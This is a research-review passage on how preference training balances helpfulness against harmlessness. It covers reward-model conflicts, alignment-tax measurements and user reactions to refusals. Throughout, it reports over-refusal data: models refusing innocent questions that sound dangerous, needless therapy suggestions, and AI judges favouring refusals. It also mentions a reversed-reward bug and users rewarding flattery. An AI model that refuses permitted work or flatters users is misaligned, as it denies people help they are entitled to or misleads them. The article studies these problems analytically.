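During training, λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Training therefore penalizes harm heavily while the model is too harmful, and much less once it is within the limit. This should help prevent the therapy problem, because a model that is already safe enough gains little from more caution.

The researchers first wanted every answer to meet the limit, but this was too hard to guarantee, so they applied it to the average across answers. A very safe answer can therefore offset an unsafe one. After three rounds of training, human evaluators found the model significantly more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca-7B, the small model it started from. The researchers had chosen Alpaca-7B partly because it produced both safe and harmful answers, which left plenty of room to improve on both goals.

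In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2, a family of models released for others to download and use. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, they used the safety score if a prompt was marked as risky or the answer's safety score was very low, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta also tested the effect of adding safety data by training six versions of the model. All six used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, while the amount of safety data ranged from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. As Meta added safety data, the safety scores rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. These scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the trial does not show whether users would have noticed a difference.

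An average can also hide losses on a few kinds of request. Meta's researchers wrote a set of innocent questions that sounded dangerous, such as one about a sweet called "Christmas crack". The models wrongly refused about 15% to 27% of these, but well under 1% of ordinary requests.

Together, these projects suggest that Anthropic's data contained two conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. The first occurs when a user wants something harmful, because no answer can fully satisfy that user and also prevent the harm, however carefully a developer collects the data. The second occurs when an innocent user gets a refusal or a recommendation of therapy. In that case, the developer can often improve both helpfulness and harmlessness. Better data and larger models mainly reduced the second conflict, which is also the one most customers would notice.

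### The same conflict inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the cause of the conflict inside the networks. They started from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. They trained each as a reward model in three ways: on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both. They repeated every run three times with different random starting points, which gave 54 reward models.

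They tested the reward models on public sets of answer pairs. The table gives average accuracy on four of these tests, where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the reward model should score higher | Trained on harmlessness only | Trained on helpfulness only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal of a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| A refusal of an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
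| An answer to an innocent request that sounds alarming | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| The better answer to an ordinary instruction (easy pairs) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |

The reward models trained only on helpfulness almost never scored refusing a dangerous request higher than complying, so a language model trained to get high scores from one of them would learn to comply. The reward models trained only on harmlessness nearly always scored refusals higher, even when the request was innocent.

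The combined reward models did as well as the helpful-only ones on ordinary instructions. They lost accuracy where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and on dangerous requests they still did worse than chance. Even when they ranked the two answers correctly, they scored them closer together, which gave a weaker signal for training. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in 2022, when their combined reward models were slightly underconfident.

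The harmlessness-only reward models did better than the helpful-only ones on some helpfulness tests that pair a good answer with one that looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. On one of these tests, the harmlessness-only models were right 65% of the time and the helpful-only models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova took this as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive. But the harmlessness-only models chose the better answer to easy, ordinary instructions only 18% of the time. They may give low scores to any answer that looks helpful, which would help only when the helpful-looking answer is wrong.

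The researchers then identified the neurons, the small units inside a network, that were in the top 10% for activity on each goal's data. About half of these were the same for both goals, compared with about 30% in a random control. When they switched off the shared neurons in the combined reward models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal changed accuracy by about one point at most.

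Shared neurons could mean the goals rely on the same useful information, such as what the user is asking for. To check, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the single-goal reward models into the combined ones. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that the two kinds of training used the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tests, the average was close to zero (−0.04), which is much weaker evidence of conflict.

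The study has two important limits as evidence on whether the conflict is unavoidable. The reward models were trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, so they inherited any problems with how Anthropic collected it. The reward models were also very small. The largest had 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest model in 2022.

Within the SmolLM2 family, the accuracy gap between combined and single-goal reward models shrank as the models got larger. On comparisons like those in their training data, the combined models were about 6 points less accurate at 135 million parameters, about 4 points at 360 million and about 1 point at 1.7 billion. This fits Anthropic's finding that larger reward models handle both goals better. In the older GPT-2 family, the gap did not shrink steadily, and the largest combined models were also the most erratic. These results do not establish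 how strong the conflict is in today's much larger commercial models, or whether it still exists in them.

### Does helpfulness training reduce harm as a by-product?

These experiments suggest that helpfulness training alone does little to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and may make it more likely to help. Bai and colleagues warned that models trained only to be helpful become easier to misuse. InstructGPT's shoplifting advice is an example of this.

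Training for helpfulness might still reduce other kinds of harm, since a rater looking for a helpful answer may also avoid one that is rude, prejudiced or false. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five such qualities before and after training. They used four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. They then trained one version by reinforcement learning with a reward model and another by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model.

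On average, they found the following relative changes:

| Quality | Change after training | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better | Both stages helped |
| Toxicity | Almost none | Small changes that roughly cancelled out |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | Supervised fine-tuning |
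| Leaks of private information | 12% higher | Training on comparisons |

Models that imitated the preferred answers became slightly more toxic because the preferred answer was often just the less bad of two bad answers. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers in the training data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers then brought toxicity down again.

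The results for stereotypes and morality are harder to interpret. To measure bias, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements and counted how often they said yes. The researchers suggested that bias rose because the models had learned from the helpfulness data to agree with users. To measure moral judgment, they asked the models whether each of 983 actions was against human morality. All of the actions were wrong, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that had merely become more likely to say yes would therefore look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. This makes the 31% improvement weak evidence of better moral judgment, and the 150% rise may overstate how prejudiced the models had become.

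The privacy test has a similar problem. A user gave the model personal information, told it to keep the information private and then asked for it. If the model revealed the information, it was following the user's latest request and ignoring the earlier one. This is a fault if someone else might later use the same conversation, but it shows obedience more than a lack of concern for privacy.

The models chose among four or five options for each TruthfulQA question, so the fall in truthfulness does not depend on a yes-or-no answer. It conflicts with earlier results for large models. The largest InstructGPT model improved on these questions, though the smallest did not, and Bai and colleagues found gains that grew with model size. Li and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger models, but the evidence suggests that the effect on truthfulness depends on size. The studies also used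 different data and scoring methods.

Because the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the study can't show what helpfulness training does by itself. It does show that training on data partly about harmlessness did not reliably reduce harms the data did not target. Anthropic's own tests of its combined models had similar results. The models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases remained close to those of the models they were trained from.

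Helpfulness training indirectly made harm reduction easier. *Constitutional AI* depended on a helpful-only model that could follow instructions to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Bai and colleagues also found that they could detect harmful requests by measuring how far they were from the ordinary requests in the helpfulness data. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, this method identified the harmful one about 85% of the time without seeing any harmful examples, and about 94% of the time with ten. In both cases, developers still had to take a further, deliberate step to reduce harm.

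### What the choice of data can reveal

Preference training can also serve harmful goals. Bai and colleagues pointed out that a developer who can train for harmlessness could reverse the sign of the score and train for harm. This had already happened by accident at OpenAI, where a bug reversed the sign while researchers were training GPT-2 on human preferences. The model learned to write fluent text with as negative a tone as possible.

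The fact that a company uses preference training therefore does not show whether it wanted helpfulness or harmlessness. The comparisons it collects are better evidence, since it has to pay for them. Anthropic's came in three batches:

| Batch | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Models that picked the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
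| Models retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic began with nearly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and ended with about 2.7 of the former for every one of the latter. It collected no harmlessness comparisons in the final batch. On the face of it, helpfulness had become the priority, even at a company that presented its work as safety research.

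The numbers have other explanations, though. A model needs fewer examples to learn to refuse than to learn to answer well, so equal concern for both goals would not require equal amounts of data. The early models were already too cautious, and more data of the same kind might have made them worse. The harmlessness work was also unpleasant, and the researchers warned crowdworkers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

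In a trial for Llama 2, Meta used about nine helpfulness examples for every safety example and still saw large gains in safety, so a small share of the data can have a large effect on behaviour. Counts of human comparisons became even less informative about a project's aims once AI models could do the judging. Anthropic used no human harmlessness labels in training for *Constitutional AI*, a project whose main purpose was to make an assistant harmless.

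## Measurements of what alignment training costs in ability

Crowdworkers rated Anthropic's assistants somewhat lower for helpfulness after harmlessness training. Researchers have also checked whether this kind of training damages more basic abilities, such as reading comprehension, French translation and mathematics. They call this damage an alignment tax. A large alignment tax would give developers a reason to skip the training even if they valued its benefits.

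### Three kinds of tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early study of whether aligning language models makes them less capable. They put a long example of helpful, honest and harmless conversation before each prompt and found that this did not make large models perform worse.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with a model without alignment training. A development tax is the money and effort spent on that training, including researchers' time, computing and payments to raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a base model and having an aligned version ready to release. A developer can sometimes trade one tax for another, for instance by spending more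 on computing to avoid a loss of ability.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the performance tax exactly. If J_before is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training, and J_after is its average score afterwards, then

tax = max(J_before − J_after, 0)

This formula counts any gain as a tax of zero. Other researchers call a gain a negative tax or an "alignment bonus". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" brings, which assumes that a loss occurs when the experiments are meant to test whether it does.

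### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public language benchmarks and named four on which reinforcement learning had made the model worse than GPT-3. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, or replies that the passage doesn't contain it. DROP's questions require counting or comparing facts in a paragraph, such as which age group in a city was the second largest. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The fourth was translation from French into English.

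The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Worked examples? | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning alone | After reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
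| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without worked examples, reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's SQuAD score by about a third and its translation score by more than a third. But its score rose from 56 to 70 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The last column shows the effect of the researchers' remedy, which was to keep training the model on some of GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise became

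average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

The first part is the usual reward, averaged over the model's answers to prompts. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and π(z) is the probability the model gives that passage. The second part falls if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, is the weight on this part. For every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight of these passages.

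The penalty in the first part already discourages the model from changing too much. The researchers tried making it stricter on their smallest model, but even when they raised β to 100 times its usual value, the SQuAD and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which look like a reading test, while the original training text covers far more kinds of writing.

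With worked examples in the prompt, the added text recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and HellaSwag and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered about 80% on SQuAD and 70% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. The recovery on SQuAD and DROP may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used those two tests to look for a good value of γ.

Some of the remaining loss on DROP may come from the form of the model's answers rather than from weaker reading ability. The test measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so "25 to 44" scores better than a full sentence containing the same figures. The model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 without worked examples, far below GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still read the paragraphs, and may just have needed to see the expected form of answer.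 The loss in translation is harder to explain this way, since about three points remained even with examples.

### The cost in computing and time

A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, about 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning with the added text took 60, about 1.6%. A developer pays for this training once per model, whereas a separate filter adds a cost to every request.

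Adding the original training text doubled the training time. If that holds for the largest model, about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days of computing went to protecting old abilities. OpenAI would then have avoided most of the performance loss by using less than 1% of the computing that GPT-3's training took. It did this although the added text made little difference to which answers raters preferred. The researchers argued that an alignment tax encourages people to use more capable but unaligned models.

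Delay may matter more to a company with rivals. OpenAI said it spent six months aligning GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It used those months to make the model more factual and easier to direct as well as to improve its refusals, so harm reduction accounts for only part of the delay.

### Larger models that kept their abilities

Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's models before and after preference training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using the average score on seven public tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The small models scored much lower after training. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher on prompts without worked examples and about the same on prompts with them.

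This pattern fits OpenAI's view that preference training unlocks abilities a base model already has, as worked examples in a prompt also do. If the training had added knowledge, scores on prompts with examples should have risen too. A customer who types a question without examples benefits either way.

The researchers found no loss in more specialised skills either. Models already trained to write Python got better at programming after preference training on ordinary conversation, which the researchers attributed to better instruction-following. They also warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about how preference training affects ability, and cited earlier findings that larger models forget less when they learn something new.

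Size can't fully explain why InstructGPT lost ability, since it was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. Without the added text, it got worse at HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's models improved. The two companies used different training procedures, and nobody has isolated which difference mattered. The choice of tests may also explain some of the difference in results. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice, while InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests where the model had to write its own answer. The only test on which Anthropic's larger models did not improve, the trivia quiz TriviaQA, also requires written answers.

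The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version trained with RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, which is no real change. However, the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. On a set of exam-style questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about one percentage point to about seven.

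Each of these measurements shows the combined effect of all of a model's preference training. InstructGPT was trained mainly for helpfulness, while Anthropic's models and GPT-4 were trained for both helpfulness and refusals. If the helpfulness data raised a model's scores by three points and the harmlessness data lowered them by three, the total would show no change, but a developer could still get higher scores by leaving out the harmlessness data.

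More recent work on mixed data has the same limitation. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used several forms of preference training on LLaMA, an older 7-billion-parameter model, with about 9,700 ordinary examples and 10,800 safety examples. With direct preference optimisation, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 58% to 13% on one set it hadn't trained on. An AI judge found 78% of its ordinary answers at least as accurate as a reference answer, compared with 76% before, but the share it found at least as concise fell from 66% to 49%. The researchers noted that the ordinary training examples favoured long answers, so this loss probably came from those examples rather than the safety ones.

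### The price of refusals on their own

Researchers can measure how much ability a model loses to harmlessness training alone by taking a finished model, adding only safety training and testing it again. Huang, Hu and colleagues did this in *Safety Tax* (2025) with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that another group had made by training an ordinary assistant on worked solutions to hard problems.

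Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, going through the set five times. They tried two versions of the set. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, each answer is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before answering. They measured ability on AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). They measured harm as the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

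| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average ability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by about seven points and only halved the harmful answers. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point drop amounts to three problems.

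The other two models in the study also lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, one of them, made by DeepSeek, lost only one point, or two questions. The other, LIMO, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The development tax was tiny because safety training on DirectRefusal took only about ten minutes on eight processors. Judged by computing costs alone, the training was almost free.

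These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, without comparisons between answers, so they do not measure how much preference training itself reduces ability. They also used a simpler recipe than a commercial developer would. Huang and colleagues modelled theirs on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, but DeepSeek describes a final stage that trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

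### Whether order, data or size explains the loss

Changing the order of training alone would probably not remove the conflict. In the first two rows of the table, where safety came first, the ordinary assistant gave harmful answers 17% of the time, and reasoning training raised this to 60%. In either order, training the model on the second skill damaged the first, at least when the second stage contained no examples of the first skill.

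Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the source of the safety data contributed to the loss of ability. Developers often use another model to write safety examples, so the model in training has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. The researchers had the model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the results. They kept the original wording where the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in *Safety Tax*. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests.

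| Safety data | Ability, original wording | Ability, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording the data recovered about three-quarters of the loss for DirectRefusal and more than half for R1-ACT, but only a fifth for STAR-1. The model still scored 9 to 16 points lower than it did before training. In further tests, its reasoning got worse as the researchers added more of the original data and better as they raised the share of reworded examples. This supports their explanation, although rewording changes more than style. DirectRefusal's reasoning was short and identical every time, and a model trained on it may learn to stop reasoning early.

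Some of the measured loss may also come from the tests, which limited each answer, including its reasoning, to 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text). On one broad test of knowledge, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the score of a similar model that doesn't write out long reasoning. s1.1-7B may often have reached the limit before finishing its answer.

Sun and colleagues changed the method of training as well. They first fine-tuned each model on 100 safety examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step the computer works out two directions in which to adjust the model, g_s to improve safety and g_r to improve reasoning. If they partly oppose each other, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

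new g_s = g_s − ( min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ) · g_r

The product g_s · g_r is negative when the safety direction g_s conflicts with the reasoning direction g_r. Suppose the model had only two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The safety adjustment would move the first parameter in the wrong direction for reasoning. The formula changes the adjustment to (0, 2), which leaves the first parameter alone and still changes the second. This fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small, so some loss can still build up.

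After training, the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. The small average decline at 7 billion included a clear loss on a set of recent programming problems, where the score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. In the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Safety improved greatly, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average rising from 44% to 93%.

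The correction formula made only a modest difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on mathematics instead of 93.1%. It also scored 90.6% when the researchers left out the ordinary problems and trained it only on safety. That is about two points below its starting score, whereas s1.1-7B fell 71 points on the same test when Xie and colleagues trained it on DirectRefusal. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has written itself, so the small loss is consistent with the idea that unfamiliar data causes much of the loss in ability. However, the two groups began with different models, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same model with the same safety data.

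The loss in ability from training on STAR-1 depends heavily on the starting model. The s1.1-7B model lost 27 points on the mathematics test. Sun and colleagues found a loss of about two points when they tested STAR-1 on a DeepSeek model of the same size. In their tests, the average loss also grew slightly with model size, from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 14 billion. Anthropic's 2022 finding that larger models avoid this loss therefore does not carry over to safety fine-tuning of reasoning models in this size range.

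The best current explanation for the loss of ability is that the safety data matches the model poorly, and that training on safety data alone makes the problem worse. The evidence comes from open models, the largest from January 2025, and may not apply to current commercial systems.

### Losses that exams do not measure

A model can retain all its mathematical ability and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this with harmless questions that sound dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When the researchers added examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but safety also fell by about three points.

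The paper describes its over-refusal rates as low. They are low compared with most of the other safety methods tested, but nearly five times the model's starting rate. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without the harmless requests, so the reassuring reasoning scores appear to come from that version, which refused nearly half of the questions used to test over-refusal. An exam-based measure would show almost no loss of ability in that model.

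OpenAI has published two methods meant to reduce such losses. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues taught reasoning models to recall OpenAI's written safety rules and work through them before answering. A model with no safety training wrote the training examples with the rules included in its prompts. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained on the examples, so that the model had to learn the rules themselves, and followed this with reinforcement learning. They reported that the models resisted manipulation better and refused fewer innocent requests. Because the examples came from a model of the same kind, the method may also have avoided the mismatch that Xie and colleagues describe.

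*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, instead of teaching the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. A dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it doesn't help. For a question about a hazardous chemical, the best strategy is often to give general information and leave out the dangerous details. The researchers found that this made models safer on ambiguous requests like this one and more helpful than models trained to refuse.

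Both results come from the company that sells the models, and they concern refusals more than reasoning ability. But they agree with the academic finding that much of the alignment tax comes from particular training methods. Developers can look for methods that reduce ability less, so not all of them have to accept the 31-point loss in *Safety Tax*, which shows how badly safety training can go.

### From a low cost to a decision

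Ouyang and colleagues repeated the warning in OpenAI's announcement: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They considered RLHF's low alignment tax good news. But a low tax doesn't explain why a developer would want to use the method.

Suppose that a developer adopts a method when

U + H > T

where U is what it expects to gain from happier users, H is what a reduction in harm is worth to it, for whatever reason, and T is the tax. If T is close to zero, a small amount of either U or H is enough. A company that cares only about sales would adopt the method, and so would one that cares only about harm. Low cost therefore makes adoption more likely without favouring either explanation.

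A negative tax is different because users benefit from the gain in ability. But the gains measured in 2022 came from training that included helpfulness, and the studies that added only refusals mostly found losses. The small gains in *SAVeR²* came from training that also included mathematics and programming problems. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a more capable model would have had a reason to collect helpfulness comparisons but no clear reason to collect harmlessness comparisons.

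A developer's decision to adopt preference training reveals more about its motives when the training greatly reduces the model's ability. If a developer kept harmlessness training that clearly made its model worse at work customers pay for, the natural explanation would be concern about harm or about the company's reputation. Such a case would most likely involve over-refusal, because that loss has been the hardest to remove and users encounter it directly.

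## How users respond to refusals and to flattery

Users generally dislike refusals, especially those that cite ethics. They rate refusals lower in direct comparisons, and with some models they are more likely to abandon the conversation after one. They can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it trained ChatGPT partly on users' approval and then had to withdraw the resulting version. A developer who followed user ratings alone would therefore have a reason to weaken harmlessness training. There is less evidence that customers will pay for safety, and most of it concerns privacy or trust.

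### Votes on refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. The models date from before 2025.

Pasch first labelled 3,500 answers by hand. A refusal counted as ethical if the model declined because of law, morality or safety, and as technical if it declined because it lacked the information or ability, for example to give the current price of gold. Answers that gave both reasons counted as ethical. If the model raised a concern but still attempted the task, the answer counted as a disclaimer. Pasch then trained a smaller language model on these labels and used it to classify all the answers. It matched the hand labels on 88% of the examples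 kept out of its training.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. Many of the ties probably come from prompts that both models refused. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of comparisons, roughly GPT-3's win rate against InstructGPT.

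When Pasch also adjusted for which models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals annoy people more because they seem judgmental. The difference may also arise because the rival answer is often worse when the refusal is technical. A model that confidently states today's gold price without access to current data is probably wrong, so a voter has some reason to prefer the refusal.

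Many of the ethical refusals were also hard to justify. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to them, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Even on prompts about illegal activity, they lost more often (34%) than they won (15%).

The effect on a model's overall rating is much smaller, because refusals were rare. If a model gives ethical refusals to 2.7% of prompts and loses 37 points on each, its overall win rate falls by about one point. At a refusal rate of 10%, it would fall by nearly four points. A developer competing for a high rank would notice that loss, but could recover most of it by answering the harmless requests the model had been refusing.

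Arena voters differ from typical customers. They chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, and some were probably testing the models' limits. They also saw a second answer beside each refusal, whereas an ordinary user sees only the refusal and may not know that another model would have helped.

### AI judges are more tolerant

A developer can also get its comparisons from AI models. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same pairs of answers to two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The judges declared far fewer ties than people did, so the fairest comparison leaves ties out:

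| Type of answer | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The judges still preferred other answers to ethical refusals, but by a much smaller margin than users did. They penalised technical refusals only slightly less than users did. After adjustment for length and similarity to the prompt, GPT-4o's penalty for technical refusals was about the same as users', and Llama's was larger.

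Pasch attributes the difference to the AI judges' own training, in which developers taught them to value refusing unsafe requests. If that is right, the judges' votes reflect an earlier decision about harmlessness and are not independent evidence that a refusal was justified. A model trained on those votes may refuse more often than its users would like, though relying on users' votes instead may produce a model that refuses too little.

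### Whether refused users leave

Voting takes little effort, so votes may exaggerate how much people care. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at whether users sent another message after the model refused their first request. The data covered 15 models and came from two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. Kireyev made use of the randomness in how language models write. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One person asked Vicuna-13b, an open model, for a slightly violent gangster's speech, got a refusal and left. Another person sent the identical prompt, got the speech and carried on. Averaged over many near-identical prompts, such differences estimate

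τ = average of [ Y(1) − Y(0) ] over the refused conversations

Each prompt was either refused or answered, so Kireyev had to estimate whether the user would have sent another message in the other case. The estimate came from similar prompts, using their text and an automatic risk score. For Koala-13b, another open model, the raw gap between refused and answered conversations in how often users sent another message was 21 points. After adjustment, it was 3 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

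Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4.1-mini, a later model, the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a narrow margin of error.

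The effect of a refusal depended on the users as well as the model. The drop after GPT-4o refusals was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. After GPT-3.5 refused, 78% of users' non-empty replies repeated or escalated the request. Sending another message is therefore an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because frustrated users may keep arguing and satisfied users may leave once they have the answer. The logs also come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and they can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription.

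### Why a developer might refuse anyway

Refusals usually protect someone other than the user. If a model declines to write a threatening letter, the intended recipient doesn't get to rate the response in Chatbot Arena. User ratings therefore reflect most of the drawbacks of refusals but little of the benefit.

They also leave out the cost of a public scandal. Suppose a refusal loses the developer c dollars of business on average, a scandal would cost it S dollars, and answering the request has a probability p of causing one. Refusing then makes commercial sense if

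p · S > c

If c is one cent and S is $10 million, both invented figures, refusing pays whenever the chance of a scandal is above one in a billion. Some requests for help with violence would easily exceed that, but a joke that merely sounds rude might not, and refusing it would only annoy the user.

A company that cared only about profit would have reason to keep refusing dangerous requests while answering more innocent ones. So would a company that cared about preventing harm, since refusing an innocent request protects nobody. Developers have moved in this direction, including Anthropic after its early models were over-cautious and OpenAI with deliberative alignment, but either motive could explain these changes.

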